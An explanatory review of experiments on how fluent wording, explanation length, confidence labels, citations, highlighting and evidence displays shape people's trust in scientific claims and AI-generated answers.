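Processing fluency is the feeling of ease during a mental task such as reading. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) cites evidence that this feeling makes people more confident and more inclined to judge a statement true. The three psychologists also worked on the experiment that compared one medical text with four.

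Their research on easy texts began with a 2012 study in which non-experts read arguments for claims about the causes of medical conditions. One version used many technical terms, and the other replaced them with familiar words. The issue was equally complex in both, so judging it soundly took the same expertise. After reading the easy version, people agreed more with the claim, felt surer of their own judgement and had less desire to consult an expert. The researchers call this the easiness effect.

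In 2017 the team found the effect with real articles too. People trusted their own judgement more after reading articles for a general audience than articles for experts, according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. The researchers suggest that simplified accounts "may induce the impression of having already obtained a fairly complete picture". A merged answer that leaves out a dispute could easily give the same impression. In discussing the findings, the British Psychological Society still considers accessible science too valuable to sacrifice.

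Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, suggest two possible reasons why easy texts make readers more confident. Readers may take an easy text as a sign that the subject itself is simple. Or easy reading may make a claim feel familiar, and people tend to believe familiar claims. In their experiment, 179 people watched animated summaries of scientific studies. Those who saw plain-language versions found the studies more credible and felt more able to evaluate them than those who saw versions written for scientists. Showing a video beforehand to counter this bias made no difference.

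Telling readers that a claim is controversial works somewhat better. Salzmann and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, doing so weakened the effect of easy wording on how much people agreed with the claim and trusted their own decision. It did not weaken the effect on how credible they found the text or how much they wanted to consult an expert. An AI answer that reports a dispute might therefore prevent some overconfidence while staying readable.

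Scharrer and colleagues suggest that a claim that contradicts readers' beliefs, like a difficult text, reminds them of the limits of their knowledge. In the 2021 experiment, 43 German students who believed that humans cause climate change read short texts about its causes. Easy wording affected their judgements only when a text supported that belief. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a smaller effect of easy wording in opposing texts.

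The easiness effect does not appear in every study. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* reports that avoiding jargon did not lead readers to overestimate their own judgement, and improved their opinion of the author's integrity. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, tested 1,467 lay readers and found that a scientific style increased trust more than easy wording did. None of these experiments used AI answers. Many AI answers combine plain wording with references, which are typical of scientific writing, so they could benefit from both effects.

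### Longer explanations and surer wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell from an AI answer whether it is right. They showed 301 US participants a model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The experiments measured readers' confidence and how closely it matched the answers' accuracy, but not how coherent readers found the answers or whether they were aware of conflicts.

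GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer being correct, which users normally don't see. They compared the readers' estimates with the models' internal confidence on two measures:

- Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy. The researchers sorted the estimates into bands, found the difference between the average estimate and the share of correct answers in each band, and averaged those differences, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. Suppose half of a reader's estimates average 90% but only 60% of those answers are right, while the other half average 60% and 50% are right. The calibration error is the average of 30 and 10, or 20 percentage points.
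- Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect discrimination gives 100%.

When 122 of the participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their discrimination (how well their confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones) was only 59% to 60%, compared with 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence. Readers' calibration error was also much larger than the models', mainly because readers were overconfident in the case of the exam questions.

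The choice of questions probably made readers look more overconfident than they would be in everyday use. The researchers included many questions on which the models had little confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to a more reliable chatbot would overestimate the models' accuracy. But this doesn't explain why readers could barely tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

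The remaining 179 people took part in an experiment with nine kinds of explanation, combining three levels of certainty with three lengths. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". It then gave a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. The researchers assigned these versions regardless of whether the answer was correct.

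More confident wording raised readers' confidence with all three models, and so did longer explanations. But the longer explanations didn't help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination between the two was 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a statement of certainty. If the same holds for AI research reports, their length could make readers more confident without helping them notice what is missing.

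Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched, such as "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was low. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most readers lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right less often than the model.

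Readers can't tell from even a well-calibrated "I am not sure" whether the sources disagree, and a model can assign high confidence to an answer that several of its sources dispute.

Cautious wording does not always make an answer less persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate their belief in factual claims and their agreement with opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses, with more facts, statistics and citations, changed beliefs most when their tone was moderately confident. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs but led fewer people to change sides. When the tone was unsure, people were more likely to move away from the AI's position, often because they had misread that position.

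### References raise trust and highlighting lowers it

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 4,927 US adults read search answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. Some participants saw only the text, which came from Google's AI Overviews, while others saw it with references or coloured highlighting. They rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was. These ratings measure trust in an answer, not confidence in its conclusion. The experiment did not measure how coherent participants found the answers or whether they were aware of conflict.

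References raised trust, and invalid or invented ones raised it about as much as valid ones. The increase was statistically significant for questions about inflation, civilian oversight of police and jobs replaced by AI, but not for the other six topics.

The highlighting marked passages orange where the model's certainty was low and green where it was high. Trust fell when people saw only orange marks, and fell less when they saw both colours. No version had green marks alone, so the experiment can't show that marking a passage as certain reduces trust, although Li and Aral write in their abstract that highlighting lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low". The smaller fall with both colours is compatible with green marks raising trust.

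Lowering readers' trust does not necessarily make it better calibrated. In an invented example, readers are 80% confident in every answer from a system that is right 80% of the time. Their average confidence matches the system's accuracy, but they can't tell which answers are wrong. If highlighting lowers their confidence in every answer to 60%, they still can't tell which are wrong, and they are now underconfident. A useful warning would lower confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones.

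Li and Aral did not test whether highlighting did this, and several of their questions have no agreed answer. Distrust also did not lead to more checking. People who saw highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the answers than people who saw plain AI text, while those who saw references clicked more and spent longer.

### When source links help readers catch mistakes

Kim and colleagues used a fictional AI, Theta, that was right half the time, and found that links could help. In the table, confidence means how sure people were of their own final answer, on a scale from 1 to 7.

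| What people saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points without an explanation and by about 6 with one. An AI Overview is closer to the second case, since it usually explains its answer. But people were more confident when they had links. With both an explanation and links, they answered correctly only 23.1% of the time when Theta was wrong, but their average confidence was 5.61.

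Readers could use the links to catch mistakes because the linked pages were real, relevant and generally accurate. The researchers had prompted ChatGPT to defend a wrong answer and then attached pages that Perplexity found, so a reader who opened a page could find information that contradicted Theta. Forty-five people wrote that they had rejected an answer for this reason. People also spent longer on the questions when they had links, especially when Theta was wrong.

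Kim and colleagues' results look more encouraging than Li and Aral's partly because the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues tested whether people accepted false answers that real pages could disprove. Li and Aral measured trust in the same text with different references, some of which led nowhere. In both experiments, links made answers seem more credible. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants even judged answers by appearance, rejecting them because they had no links.

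An ordinary merged answer is harder to check this way because the system wrote it from pages like those it cites, so those pages are less likely to contradict it. When Theta provided links, people opened at least one only about a quarter of the time. In everyday searches, people click the links inside AI summaries much less often than that.

Showing the relevant passages beside an answer would save readers from opening links. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. People who saw three relevant passages judged the facts about as accurately as people who had the whole article, and more quickly. Those who saw an AI-written explanation of each fact were also quick but missed more errors. Passages from the source seem to help readers check facts more than further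 AI commentary does, at least when each fact has only one source.

### Several links to one original source

A long list of links can also make a claim look better supported than it is. In four experiments reported in *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), people were about as confident in a conclusion when several reports relied on one primary source as when the reports relied on independent ones. This happened even right after participants had said that independent sources made a conclusion more believable.

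Suppose an AI answer about supplement X cites six pages: the seller's website, three news stories, a health blog and an online shop. All six may describe the same 40-person trial. Another answer might cite five pages that report separate trials and a sixth that reviews them all. Both answers link to six different websites, but the first relies on results from 40 people and the second on results from 1,360 people across five trials.

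A list of citations identifies the pages that published a claim, but it doesn't show whether their evidence came from the same source. Checking that every page supports the claim doesn't help, because pages that copied it will also support it. Readers would have to trace the claim on each page back to the original study, and many news stories and blogs don't link to one.

Several news reports of the same trial could justify some extra confidence in its findings, because each journalist may have asked other experts whether the trial was sound. But this depends on how much checking each journalist did, which a row of links doesn't show.

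Repetition also influences language models, so a system might give more weight to the side with more copies and then cite those copies as support. The system could avoid misleading readers by grouping its links by origin and adding a note such as "All six pages report the same trial of 40 people, which the seller paid for."

### Warnings and evidence displays tested in 2026

Designers have tried to give readers better grounds for confidence than fluent text and a list of links. The displays tested in 2026 mostly show the model's confidence or how well the sources support its claims, and few show whether the sources disagree.

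#### Uncertainty scores for words and reasoning steps

A single confidence score can't show which part of an answer is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared a single score with more detailed ones in an experiment with 192 people. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the other three saw a score for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word.

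Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, ranging from 61.7% to 65.7%, and the group with no scores had the highest figure. The scores did change people's behaviour:

- Scores for individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%.
- Scores for reasoning steps cut the share of questions on which people opened a link from 55.7% to 31.8%, and web searches from 34.2% to 24.7%.
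- Scores for the whole answer and for reasoning steps made people less confident in their own answers. Scores for words had no clear effect on this.

The fall in link-clicking is worrying because the scores were meant to encourage appropriate caution. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the display alone. The scores came from the model and were not always reliable, so more accurate ones might still help.

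All three displays show only the model's confidence. The display of reasoning steps comes closest to showing disagreement, because it sorts arguments into those for and against the main claim. But the model generated those arguments, and the display doesn't attribute opposing ones to different sources, so a reader can't tell whether any researcher holds the opposing view.

#### Matching each claim with its evidence

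PaperTrail is a tool that breaks an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and lists claims in the papers that the answer omits. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested the tool with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. The participants edited AI-written text about four papers on Mars exploration, using PaperTrail for one task and ordinary source citations for another.

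Participants trusted the AI significantly less with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations (averaging 3.68 and 4.22 on a seven-point scale). Their confidence in their edits and the finished text did not differ significantly (4.05 and 4.27).

People trusted the AI less with PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of its text. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the text people left unchanged, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no edits. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the AI more also edited less, but this relationship disappeared with PaperTrail.

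Time pressure is one likely reason. The researchers asked people to spend about 20 minutes on each task, the system responded slowly, and participants found PaperTrail harder to use. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The measure of reliance is also imperfect, because someone who checks a paragraph carefully and finds nothing wrong will leave it unchanged. With only 26 people, the study could have missed a modest effect.

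PaperTrail shows more than model confidence, but it does not identify conflicts between sources. If an answer left out a paper's contrary finding, it could appear among the omitted claims, but the reader would still have to pick it out from the other omissions and recognise that it contradicted another paper.

#### Notes about what an answer leaves out

A coverage note gives readers less to sort through. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested a note warning that a response "focuses on just one aspect" and naming topics it may have missed. They compared it with two other aids, a list of supporting passages and links from each statement to its source. People saw a better and a worse response to the same question and said which they trusted more, first without an aid and then with one.

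Participants preferred the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons without an aid and in 165 with one. They switched from the worse response to the better one in 19 comparisons with coverage notes, 23 with supporting passages and 27 with statement-level links. Coverage notes may have helped less because people could often see for themselves that a response was narrow.

The evidence is limited, because only 21 crowd workers took part and six of them did a large share of the comparisons. The aids also accurately pointed out the worse response's faults, so the test shows that people often act on a correct warning. A real system would have to detect its own omissions before it could give such a warning.

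The notes describe topics missing from an answer, not the model's confidence or conflicts between sources. For supplement X, readers could learn from a note that the answer didn't cover side effects. They would not learn that the largest trial in people with high blood pressure found no benefit, unless the system treated contrary findings as a missing topic.

#### Confidence labels and a warning that sources disagree

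The largest of these tests, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), included a few warnings about disagreement. It showed 5,151 US users of generative AI one chatbot answer each, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it appeared with no indicator, with source icons, with one of three displays of high or low confidence, or with source icons and a sentence suggesting high or low confidence.

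Confidence indicators had disappointingly little effect on how people judged answers. People rated answers with high-confidence indicators as slightly more accurate than those with low-confidence ones, at 3.77 and 3.62 on a five-point scale. Trust also varied slightly with the type of indicator, and was highest for simple confidence labels and lowest for percentages. These differences in trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right and no longer needed the indicator.

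Part of the problem may be that people disagree about what AI confidence means. In the team's interviews with eight users, some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to check it again.

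Most of the indicators showed model confidence or the presence of sources, but the low-confidence sentence in the medical answer directly reported a conflict between sources: "not all the sources I checked agree on this information". The physics version mentioned possible disagreement "in the math world". Because the researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of accuracy, some people saw this warning beside a correct use of Newton's second law, where no such disagreement exists.

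Low confidence reduced perceived accuracy by a similar amount in all four formats, so sentences of this kind showed no sign of working better than a plain label. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of reporting a conflict, because the sentences differed between topics and always appeared with source icons. The medical warning also didn't say which sources disagreed or what doses they recommended. The researchers asked readers about accuracy, trust and whether the chatbot gave enough information to evaluate its answer, but not whether they had noticed that the sources disagreed.
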